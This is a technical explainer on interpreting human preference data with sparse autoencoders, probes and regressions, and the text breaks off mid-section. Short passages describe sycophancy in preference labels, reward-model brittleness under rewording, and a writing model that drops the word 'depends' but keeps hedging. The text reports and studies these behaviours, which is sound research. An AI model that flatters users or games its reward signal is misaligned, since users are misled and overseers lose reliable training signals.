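# Relating learned concepts in language models to human preference judgements

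## Preference pairs, judges and concepts inside a model

Developers of language models collect many judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use them to train and compare their systems. Each judgement is stored as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the preferred one. The dataset does not record why that response was preferred. Researchers who relate learned concepts to preference judgements try to identify possible reasons. They take features that a neural network has learned from text, describe them in plain words, and estimate which ones are associated with a response being preferred.

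*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response is a direct yes, on the grounds that a hot dog is meat in a split roll. The other, decorated with emojis, is that it depends on individual beliefs. An annotator (a person who chooses between the two) might pick the first because they like direct answers, agree that a hot dog is a sandwich, find emojis irritating, or favour whichever response is longer. A single choice fits all of these explanations equally well. To separate them, a researcher needs many pairs in which directness, opinion, emojis and length do not always occur together.

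### From choices to scores

InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, is a well-documented example of how such data is collected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were separate observations, the model they trained on them overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all pairs from a prompt together. The overlap also matters to anyone who analyses such a dataset later, because 36 pairs from one ranking are much weaker evidence than 36 pairs from 36 prompts.

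Pairs like these train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which would predict the next word, with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they mostly use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used. In it, the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

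$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the direct hot dog answer 1.4 and the "it depends" answer 0.4. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the direct answer wins is about 0.73. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded choice. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out this loss in current notation. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the annotator chose the direct answer and 1.31 if they chose the other one, in which case the correction is larger.

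Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 would give the same 0.73, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. The formula also doesn't represent why annotators disagree. If seven annotators in ten want a direct answer and three want the nuanced one, a score difference of 0.85 fits the split. The same difference would fit equally well if all ten were undecided and each chose the direct answer 70% of the time.

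Real labels are noisy in this way. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested and everyone chose independently, that rate would mean that about 16% of labels went against the generally favoured response. Labels also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could reasonably label the same pair in opposite ways under the two sets of instructions.

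Other datasets differ in who the annotators were and what they were asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. For HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website vote between answers that usually come from different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, as part of a project designed to study diverse values. A vote for the direct hot dog answer would therefore be slightly different evidence in each dataset.

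A language model can also do the choosing. A model judge is a language model instructed to choose between two responses or to score one. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish generative judges, which produce a verdict in words, such as the letter of the better response, from reward models, which produce a number for each response. Developers also use model judges' verdicts as training labels, in which case any regularities in the labels are the judge's.

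### What a dataset can measure and what its labels express

Movva and colleagues split the making of a preference dataset into the three sources it draws on. With p for the prompt, r_A and r_B for the responses and y for the label, the probability of any record is a product:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Somebody writes a prompt, two responses to it are generated, usually by one or more language models, and somebody labels them. This gives two definitions, depending on where a concept appears in the resulting data.

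A *measurable preference* is a concept on which the two responses differ often enough for a preference to show. It depends on the prompts and responses, not on the labels. If both responses to every hot dog question were direct, no number of annotators could show whether people like direct answers. An *expressed preference* is a concept that predicts which response the annotator chose, so identifying one requires the labels. When an expressed preference is missing, annotators may have seen the contrast many times and not cared, or they may never have seen it.

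The way developers generate responses therefore limits what they can learn from preference labels. Annotators for PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and Community Alignment received the same instruction for starting conversations. But PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four answers with diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in content and values. Even with ten times as many PRISM labels, developers would still learn little about people's preferences on content and values.

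An expressed preference for a concept is a correlation between that concept and annotators' choices. The annotator may have reacted to something else that tends to accompany the concept, and response length is the most commonly suspected cause. This matters a great deal for deciding what people want, but less for predicting what a model will learn from the data, because training can exploit a correlation whether or not it reflects anyone's reasons.

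### Activations, embeddings, probes and sparse autoencoders

To find concepts in text at this scale, researchers work with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. A response has many tokens, so a researcher who wants one vector per response has to choose how to get it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* averages over all the response's tokens, while Mukherjee and Sitaram take the vector at the position just before the judge's verdict. An embedding model avoids this choice because it outputs a single vector, called a text embedding, for a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

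A single number in such a vector rarely corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. Networks can represent more features than their vectors have entries by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. There are two common ways to find these directions.

The simpler one is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations while the model stays unchanged. Training it requires choosing a concept in advance and labelling examples of that concept. Given a thousand responses marked "direct" or "hedged", for example, a probe finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups.

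A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a small network that rewrites a vector h as a combination of a few features and then tries to rebuild h from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W and offsets b, in the standard version by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total activity in z, so most entries of z are zero for any given text. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction. To turn a feature into a concept feature, a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis".

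This training objective does not refer to preferences. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) criticises SAE-based reward functions on these grounds, arguing that features learned in a separate process need not be relevant to preference. The criticism is fair, but it matters less when the aim is to describe a dataset, because one can use the preference labels afterwards to identify the relevant features. Even a feature that predicts no choices helps show what the dataset could have measured.

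### Three places to look for a concept

The vectors can come from an embedding model that describes the text, the model that judges it, or the model that writes it. Studies of all three report "features" with similar-looking descriptions, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

A separate embedding model plays no part in choosing the preferred response, so if its features show that hedged answers tend to lose, that finding describes the responses and the labels. The main advantage of this approach is that it works for human annotators, whose activations can't be extracted, as well as for model judges.

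*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) studies features inside a reward model. GPT-4o describes the features, which are then classed as positive or negative according to whether their activity rises or falls with human preference. One positive feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to calculation and programming. Although the features come from the model that produces the scores, they are still classed by correlation. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that people tend to confuse when interpreting this kind of result. The first is that information about a preference can be decoded from a judge's activations, meaning that a probe can predict the human label from them. The second is that editing the activations can change the verdict, which establishes causal influence. The third is that the judge actually used that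 information in reaching its own verdict. They claim to have shown the first two but not the third.

To describe what a model that writes has learned from feedback, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, define a learned feedback pattern as a difference in activations that the feedback training caused and that makes the outputs do better under the training objective. Writers and judges are not sharply distinct, because a chat model can also read the text to be judged. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from SAE features of Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model. Some of the ten features most useful for telling truthful from untruthful statements have descriptions like "WRONG, untrue remarks".

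A concept found with the embedding model need not carry over to the reward model or the writing model. In a dataset where direct answers mostly beat hedged ones, an embedding-based analysis would correctly find that hedged answers tend to lose. A reward model trained on the same pairs could fit them by lowering the score whenever the word "depends" appears. A writing model trained against that reward model could then drop the word and go on hedging in other phrases. All three are consistent with the data, but they would treat a response that hedges without saying "depends" differently. Reward models do show this sort of brittleness. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, GPT-4o, instructed to preserve the meaning, reworded responses at the few positions where the score was most sensitive, and repeated this until the ranking of the two responses flipped.

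Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE can produce features that are absent from the activations it was trained on, or that combine several real features, so looking inside the right model does not guarantee an accurate account of its concepts.

### From chosen attributes to discovered ones

The earliest studies tested attributes that researchers already suspected of influencing preferences, above all length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 preset attributes, such as which response was more truthful or less assertive. In effect, it replaced the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of these comparisons. The sum predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter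 reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive attributes, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

The re-examination by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that the sycophancy result is weaker than its reputation. They graded how far each response validated the user's claims, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the less validating response won from the share in which the more validating one won. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The concept "matches the user's beliefs" had covered both flattery and correct confirmation. In general, an analysis that uses a preset list can find only the concepts somebody put on it, at the level of detail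 they chose.

SAEs offered a way to work without the list, though the first attempts were modest. In 2023 Marks, Abdullah and colleagues tried them on small open language models, from the Pythia family, that they had tuned towards positive sentiment. The rewards came from a table of word scores or a sentiment classifier, so "reward model" here meant whatever the tuned model had internalised. In the smallest model, 21 of 50 feature descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, against 13 before tuning. But the texts used to describe the features were film reviews, which probably influenced the descriptions, and the team said the data gave no clear picture of what the model had learned about its reward.

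Their fuller study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), had mixed results. It used probes on SAE outputs to recover the word scores that had served as rewards. The rank correlation with the true scores was very weak but statistically detectable for the best of three models, at 0.093, and indistinguishable from chance for the other two. On the coarser task of telling positive from negative feedback, in models tuned on preference pairs, probes were right at least 99.8% of the time. But they were separating texts deliberately rewritten to be more or less harmful. That contrast would probably be detectable in a model that had never seen the feedback, and the reported accuracies include no untuned model for comparison.

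From 2025, research focused more on finding concepts automatically in the preference data itself. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) uses 21 categories of preference and shows how their mix varies between topics such as computer science and the arts. Inverse Constitutional AI, also from 2025, prompts language models to propose principles that would explain the labels. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* instead applies SAEs to text embeddings of the responses in six datasets, and finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each. *What's in My Human Feedback?* develops this approach into a full procedure for seven datasets.

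## Extracting and naming the concepts on which two responses differ

Movva and colleagues turn each preference pair into a single vector before they look for concepts in it. They embed the two responses separately with text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that outputs 1,536 numbers for each text, and subtract:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes most of what the responses have in common. Both hot dog answers discuss hot dogs, sandwiches and definitions, so the parts of the embeddings that encode those topics largely cancel. The remainder reflects how the answers differ, such as in directness and use of emojis. Many features of an SAE trained on single responses would represent topics, which rarely help explain a choice between two answers to the same question.

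This vector leaves out the prompt. Movva and colleagues suspect that a response usually contains the relevant details of the request, as when travel advice begins by restating the destination and budget. They tested this by predicting human choices from embeddings with and without the prompt and comparing the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that it lost (0.5 is guessing). The average AUC was 0.717 for responses alone, 0.722 with the prompt added, and 0.726 with terms for how prompt and response interact. On HH-RLHF the interaction terms helped more, raising the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Leaving out the prompt therefore lowers the AUC only slightly on most datasets, but it prevents features from representing concepts that depend on the prompt, such as hedging in answer to a yes-or-no question.

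### Why the features are signed, and why there are so few

The SAE rewrites this difference as 32 features. It departs from the standard version in having no ReLU, so a feature can take negative values:

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(W_e e_\Delta + b_e), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_d z + b_d$$

If one feature represents emojis, a value of 2 means response A uses more of them, −2 means response B does, and 0 means the responses don't differ in their use of emojis. With ReLU, a pair in which only B used emojis would also get 0, like a pair with no emojis. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU learn two features for the same concept, one for each response, which wastes a feature.

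BatchTopK replaces the penalty that kept most features at zero. In a batch of B pairs, it keeps the B·K activations with the largest absolute values, since features are signed, and sets the rest to zero. With K = 4, 32 features and 100 pairs, it keeps 400 of the 3,200 activations. The average pair then has four active features, but a pair whose responses differ in many ways can have nine, and a pair with nearly identical responses can have none. The SAE also reconstructs the difference from its first eight features alone, and the training loss adds the error of this reconstruction to the error with all 32. Researchers call this a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested dolls. The added error term encourages the first eight features to represent broad contrasts and leaves finer ones to the other 24.

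Thirty-two is a tiny number for an SAE. Those trained on a language model's activations often have tens of thousands of features, because they have to represent everything that might occur in a huge body of text. Two answers to one prompt differ in far fewer ways. Movva and colleagues tried dictionaries of 16, 32, 64 and 128 features on all seven datasets, and the larger ones did not predict choices any better. The share of features that were both accurately described and distinct from one another fell from 39.3% at 32 to 29.2% at 128. (These percentages are mainly useful for comparing sizes. Elsewhere the paper reports 18.0 such features out of 32, or 56%, and does not explain the difference.)

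The number of distinct features can still rise as their share falls. On Community Alignment, it rose from 24 to 72 when the dictionary grew from 32 to 128 features. The extra 48 concepts add almost nothing when predicting choices, but they matter a great deal for listing everything the dataset could measure, and a researcher with that aim might reasonably accept some duplicates to get them. Movva and colleagues call the dictionary size a judgement call and suggest more features for varied datasets and a higher K for long responses.

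None of this requires preference labels, so a developer can inspect the features before paying annotators. Ties can also help train the SAE, even though they are useless for estimating what people prefer.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues sample five pairs from the top 5% of its activations and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the responses. They ask for one concise, concrete attribute and give "is helpful" as an example that is not concrete enough. GPT-5 must also describe the feature in terms of response A, which is why so many names are negative. If every B response recommends an app and no A response does, the correct description is "doesn't emphasize tech solutions".

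They repeat this with different samples to get five candidate descriptions, and then test each one on 300 pairs that played no part in writing it. GPT-5 mini reads the description and both responses, and answers +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation of these answers with the feature's activations:

$$\text{fidelity}_j = \mathrm{corr}_i\,(z_{ij},\,a_{ij}), \qquad a_{ij} \in \{-1, 0, +1\}$$

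The description with the highest fidelity becomes the feature's name. A feature stays in the analysis only if its fidelity is significant at p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 32 features, the threshold for each is about 0.0016.

Passing that test is strong evidence that a name has some connection with its feature, but a name can pass without describing the feature well. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the activations. The average fidelity was 0.33, which accounts for about 11%. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the answers take three values while the activations vary continuously. Still, most names evidently capture only part of what makes a feature active. Movva and colleagues accept this and recommend treating a name as a starting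 point, then reading pairs with a range of activation values.

The reported fidelities are somewhat too high because the same score is used to choose the best of five descriptions and to decide whether it passes. This shouldn't let many false names through. Even if no description had any connection with its feature, 160 attempts at a threshold of 0.0016 would produce an average of about 0.25 passes per dataset. A description that applies far more widely than its feature would be a bigger problem, because the feature is active on all 300 test pairs. A feature that is active only for emojis in jokes could pass under the name "uses emojis", and nobody would notice that it was zero for emojis elsewhere.

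To check that the SAE was useful, Movva and colleagues ran the same naming procedure on two simpler sets of 32 features. One was the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance. The other came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. On average across the seven datasets, 19.6 SAE features passed the fidelity test, compared with 12.7 coordinates and 4.9 principal components. The paper's full lists contain 16 to 31 passing SAE features per dataset, with an average nearer 23. This discrepancy is also unexplained, but it doesn't affect the ranking. The SAE probably did better because its features are sparse. Nearly every pair has some value on every principal component, so the five most extreme pairs may have little in common that a reader could name.

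Movva and colleagues also checked the feature descriptions against human judgement. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained why they chose a response, and a language model was asked whether any of the pair's four active features matched the explanation. At least one did in 60.4% of 5,000 cases. The rate was 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features, which is high for features absent from the pair and suggests that many descriptions are general enough to fit almost anything. Three machine learning researchers from outside the team also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the researchers rated only the wording, so their ratings don't show whether each description is right for its feature.

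### Whether another run would find the same features

To test whether the features reflected the dataset rather than the random seed or the choice of embedding model, Movva and colleagues trained a second SAE on HH-RLHF from a different seed, and another on embeddings from ModernBERT, an open model. They matched each original feature to the feature in each new SAE with the most similar description.

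Most of the matches the paper prints are convincing. For example, "Refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" in one run pairs with "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content" in the other. One match between embedding models is much weaker. It pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action with one for responding briefly and without specific detail, which could describe almost any short answer. Every feature has a nearest match, however distant, so the important number is how many features have a close one. The paper gives ten example pairs but doesn't report that number. Both checks cover only one dataset, HH-RLHF. They make it plausible that the main contrasts in that dataset recur, but a researcher who wants to rely on a particular feature should retrain the SAE a few times to check that it reappears.

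### Features that predict well are harder to name

An SAE trained without the labels may miss what matters most to the judge. To measure this effect, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, compared five ways to extract 32 features. They used 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, judged by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because the same judges labelled every pair, the researchers could train one SAE on all three datasets, whereas Movva and colleagues had trained one per dataset.

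Two of the methods, differential PCA and the differential SAE, work on the differences between the responses' embeddings, without labels. Another trains a larger SAE with 128 features and uses Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, to select the 32 features that best predict a judge's choices. The two supervised methods first train a small neural network to predict those choices, then apply PCA or an SAE to its second-to-last layer.

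| Method | Features with a passing description, of 32 | AUC for GPT-5.1 | AUC for Claude | AUC for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Differential SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Differential SAE with Lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The SAE's advantage over PCA in nameable features is close to that in the earlier ablation, although the test differed slightly. Wedgwood and colleagues checked each description on 100 pairs with large activations, which should be easier to classify than pairs from the full range. Selecting features with Lasso seems a poor trade, since it raised AUC by 0.01 or 0.02 but lost between one and eleven nameable features.

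Supervision has a much larger effect. Wedgwood and colleagues take the jump in AUC as evidence that the relation between embedding differences and judgements is strongly nonlinear. It may be, but their supervised network also had more information. Its input combines the prompt's embedding, the response's embedding, their product and their absolute difference, so it could learn that a one-word answer is good when the user asked for one word. The differential methods never received the prompt. Movva and colleagues got only small gains from adding it, which suggests that the prompt alone may not explain the gap, but they were using human labels and linear models. A logistic regression on the network's inputs would help separate the two explanations. Wedgwood and colleagues mention such a baseline but leave it out of the comparison.

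Part of the gap could also be an artefact of how the data were split. They trained the network on 80% of the pairs and later used 80% to fit the regression that produces the AUC, but did not say whether the two splits were the same. If the splits differed, the network had already been trained on many of the regression's test pairs, and the supervised scores are too high.

Supervised features are unsuitable for describing a dataset, whatever the true size of the gap. They omit contrasts that the judge ignored, which researchers also want to know about. Each judge needs its own list of features, so judges cannot be compared on a common set of concepts. Wedgwood and colleagues used the differential SAE for the rest of their analysis.

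### Starting from a language model's activations

Researchers who want to know what a particular model represents have to use its activations instead of the embeddings, and then make several choices that are already fixed in an embedding model.

The first choice is which layer to use. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, computes a vector of 3,584 numbers for every token at each of 28 layers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which studies error correction rather than preferences, extracts the vectors from all 28. That is practical for probes, which take little compute to train. Training a good SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use whichever layer already has one.

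Comparing responses also requires combining the vectors of many tokens. *Interpretability without actionability* averages over the input tokens for its probes but takes only the last token for the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate activation into the words the model would predict from it. Averaging weakens features that appear in only part of a response. For example, a 20-token refusal at the start of a 400-token response makes up only 5% of the average. Taking the last token avoids this dilution, and in a model that reads from left to right, it is the only position computed from the whole response. But its activation may mostly encode what to write next.

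Researchers can subtract one response from the other before or after applying the SAE. Movva and colleagues subtract the embeddings first and train the SAE on the differences. An existing SAE for a language model is trained on ordinary activations rather than differences between them, so a researcher using one would normally encode each response separately and then subtract the feature values. Because of the ReLU, the two procedures give different results. Encoding first lets the researcher keep the existing feature descriptions, but these were written for single passages of text and may not describe what distinguishes two responses.

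A simpler method extracts one direction from contrastive pairs, which are texts that differ in a chosen concept. To get a direction for hedging, a researcher would write hedged and direct versions of many answers and average the difference in activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{hedged}} - h_i^{\text{direct}}\right)$$

The dot product of v with a new response's activation then measures how hedged the response is. Like a probe, this method can only find a concept that somebody thought of first, and v also includes anything else that consistently differs between the versions. Hedged answers tend to be longer, so v will probably measure length as well. Applying the same formula to preferred and rejected responses doesn't require choosing a concept in advance, but it produces a single direction that mixes every reason for preferring a response. SAEs are meant to separate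 these reasons.

### Building the concepts in during training

Guide Labs, an interpretability company, instead trains the language model to use named concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the result, an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. To build the list of concepts, they had a language model write free-form tags for millions of passages, grouped nearly 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and merged the groups into about 33,600 content concepts. They added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

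Just before Steerling-8B predicts a word, it splits its internal vector into a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here k_i is the activation of labelled concept i and K_i is its direction. The second sum is the same for unlabelled concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each predicted word. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names the about 100,000 unlabelled concepts using the words each one most strongly promotes.

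Guide Labs argues against SAEs on the grounds that activations can be split into directions in infinitely many ways and nothing in the activations makes one of them correct. This objection applies equally to an SAE on embeddings, and it is a good reason to care about the missing match rate between seeds. But with a fixed list of concepts, the people and models that wrote and grouped the tags make the choice instead. Guide Labs tested its concept names more rigorously than Movva and colleagues tested theirs. For 34 concepts, people saw the words most associated with each one and rated several possible names without knowing their source. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but incorrect concepts 2.72.

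So far Guide Labs has mainly used these concepts to explain and steer Steerling-8B's own output. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), for example, describes tracing harmful answers to concepts and suppressing those concepts. Developers often use preference data in post-training, but Madsen and colleagues post-trained the model entirely on example dialogues, with no preference pairs.

A researcher could still run both responses of a pair through the model and subtract their concept activations, which would provide named features without a separate naming step. I doubt the concept list would suit this purpose well. Science accounts for 38% of its concepts and technology for 15%, but two answers to one prompt usually share a topic. The differences that matter in preference data are more often in manner, which the list covers mainly through its 80 tone labels. Pooling would also need care,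 because training combines token activations into the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage, 1 − ∏(1 − k). If a concept had an activation of 0.01 at every token, this formula would give 39% for a 50-token response and 78% for a 150-token one, so longer responses would appear to contain more of every concept.

### Asking a language model for principles

Inverse Constitutional AI expresses every concept in plain language instead of as a vector, so nobody has to name features afterwards. It shows a language model individual preference pairs, asks for principles that would explain the choices, groups similar proposals, and ranks them by having a model apply them to the data.

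Movva and colleagues compared this method with theirs on five datasets, taking each method's ten leading concepts per dataset. With length held fixed, 43 of their 50 SAE features significantly predicted choices, against 28 of the 50 principles. In a regression that included both sets, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, eight principles remained significant in the joint regression and only four features did.

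The developers of one of the two methods made the comparison, and counting significant concepts favours methods that produce specific ones. Broad principles such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics" overlap, so fewer of them remain significant when tested together. But the principles also missed some large effects, including Chatbot Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers over refusals and for headings and lists. This is possibly because a language model asked to justify a choice tends to suggest respectable reasons, although nobody has tested this here. Inverse Constitutional AI also starts from the choices, so it cannot list contrasts that annotators saw and ignored. Its broad principles and the SAE's narrower features seem to complement each other, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

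### Duplicate features, vague names and missing concepts

Even a list of 32 features contains duplicates. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Movva and colleagues list both "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing" and "fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing" as features. The PRISM list has separate features for not mentioning being an AI, not identifying as an assistant, and avoiding the phrase "As an AI". If such features measure the same thing, a regression that includes them all will split one effect among them, so each may look unimportant.

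Features that look like duplicates sometimes measure different things. Among the Reddit features, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" is associated with a 29-point higher win rate, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" is associated with a 10-point lower one. Nearly any response that fits one name fits the other, so neither name captures what distinguishes the two features, and finding the difference would require reading the response pairs. Other names, such as "directly answers prompt with substantive, relevant info", are probably accurate, but they come close to describing a good answer, so it is unsurprising that people prefer responses that fit them.

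The hardest failure to notice is a concept missing from the feature list. The lists for PRISM and Community Alignment each lack a concept that is common in the other. PRISM's most common named contrasts include whether the response gives an informative answer at all (active in 23% of pairs) and whether it declines to express an opinion on a controversial topic (20%), but none of Community Alignment's 31 named features concerns refusing to answer. Community Alignment's most common contrasts include whether the response recommends traditional, cautious choices (20%) and whether it emphasises sustainability (13%), but none of PRISM's 23 named features concerns sustainability.

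Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to PRISM's use of many models and Community Alignment's use of one. This is plausible, but different people wrote the prompts for the two datasets, which could also explain some of the difference.

Responses may differ on a concept even if no feature represents it. The concept might occur too rarely to be among the 32 features, or the embedding might not encode it. Factual correctness is an example of the second case, which is partly why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. To check for a particular concept directly, one can ask a language model which response in each pair shows more of it. Movva and colleagues did this for a dozen concepts on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets, and excluded any dataset in which a concept distinguished fewer than 5% of pairs. If a concept is that rare, the developer needs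 to generate new responses that differ on it.

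## Estimating how strongly each concept goes with the preferred response

To estimate which features go with the preferred response, Movva and colleagues bring in the labels and fit a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_{ij} + \gamma x_i)$$

Here y_i is 1 if the annotator chose response A in pair i and 0 if they chose B. z_ij is the value of feature j for pair i, and is positive if A has more of the concept. The control term x_i is the number of words in A minus the number in B. Including it means that β_j measures how strongly the concept goes with the preferred response among pairs with the same length difference. The intercept α sets the prediction when z_ij and x_i are both zero, γ is the coefficient for length, and σ is the logistic function. The formula is in effect a Bradley-Terry model with an intercept, in which a weighted sum of z_ij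 and x_i replaces the difference in scores.

Movva and colleagues first rescale z and x to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so β_j describes a rise of one standard deviation in the feature. Such a rise adds β_j to the log-odds of A winning, which multiplies the odds by exp(β_j). With β_j = 0.8 the multiplier is 2.23. A pair at even odds moves to 2.23 to 1, or 69%, while a pair already at 90% moves only to 95%. (The paper's text has exp(β_j) multiplying the log-odds, which must be a slip. The log-odds of an even pair are zero, and multiplying zero would change nothing.)

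The estimate also depends on which pairs enter the regression. Movva and colleagues leave out ties. From PRISM's rankings of four responses, they pair only the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one. For Reddit, they keep pairs where the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. Both rules select clear-cut comparisons, so effects in these two datasets are probably larger than they would be across all pairs.

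### From a coefficient to a change in win rate

Few readers can picture a change in log-odds, so Movva and colleagues also report a length-controlled change in win rate. They refit the regression with the feature reduced to its sign: D is 1 if A has more of the concept and 0 if B does, and they exclude pairs where the feature is zero. The change in win rate is then the average, over n pairs, of the difference between two predictions:

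$$\Delta_{\text{win}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta + \gamma x_i) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma x_i)\big]$$

Suppose that for emojis β is 0.8 and α is −0.4, and that the two responses are equally long. A's predicted win rate is σ(−0.4), or 40.1%, if B has more emojis, and σ(0.4), or 59.9%, if A has more, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. If γ were 0.5 and A were longer by one standard deviation, the two rates would be 52.5% and 71.1%, a difference of 18.6 points. The logistic curve flattens away from 50%, so a concept changes the prediction less when a difference in length has already moved it towards one response.

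The intercept in this example is minus half of β because Movva and colleagues swap responses A and B at random before the analysis. Any pair could equally have appeared the other way round, so A's chance of winning when A has more emojis must equal B's chance when B has more. At equal length this gives

$$\sigma(\alpha + \beta) = 1 - \sigma(\alpha) = \sigma(-\alpha), \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha = -\beta/2$$

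In a finite sample, the intercept equals −β/2 only approximately. An intercept far from this value would suggest that the responses had not been swapped properly and that their position was affecting the labels.

Each published change is the difference between two predicted win rates that lie equally far above and below 50%. A change of −31 points therefore means that a response with the concept is predicted to win 34.5% of the time, not 19%, and a response without it 65.5% of the time. The largest effect on Chatbot Arena is this −31 points, for refusing a request. The largest on Community Alignment is −48 points, for writing narrative prose instead of lists, which corresponds to a win rate of 26%.

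Reducing the feature to its sign makes the result easier to interpret, but it treats one extra emoji the same as twenty. The result also applies to the feature rather than its name, so if the name "uses emojis" fits the feature only loosely, the change in win rate for responses that use emojis could be quite different. To estimate an effect for the description itself, one can replace z with a language model's direct comparison of the two responses, as Movva and colleagues do when they compare datasets.

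### One concept at a time, or all together

The regression above contains a single concept, so its coefficient absorbs the effects of other concepts that tend to occur with it. A joint regression includes several:

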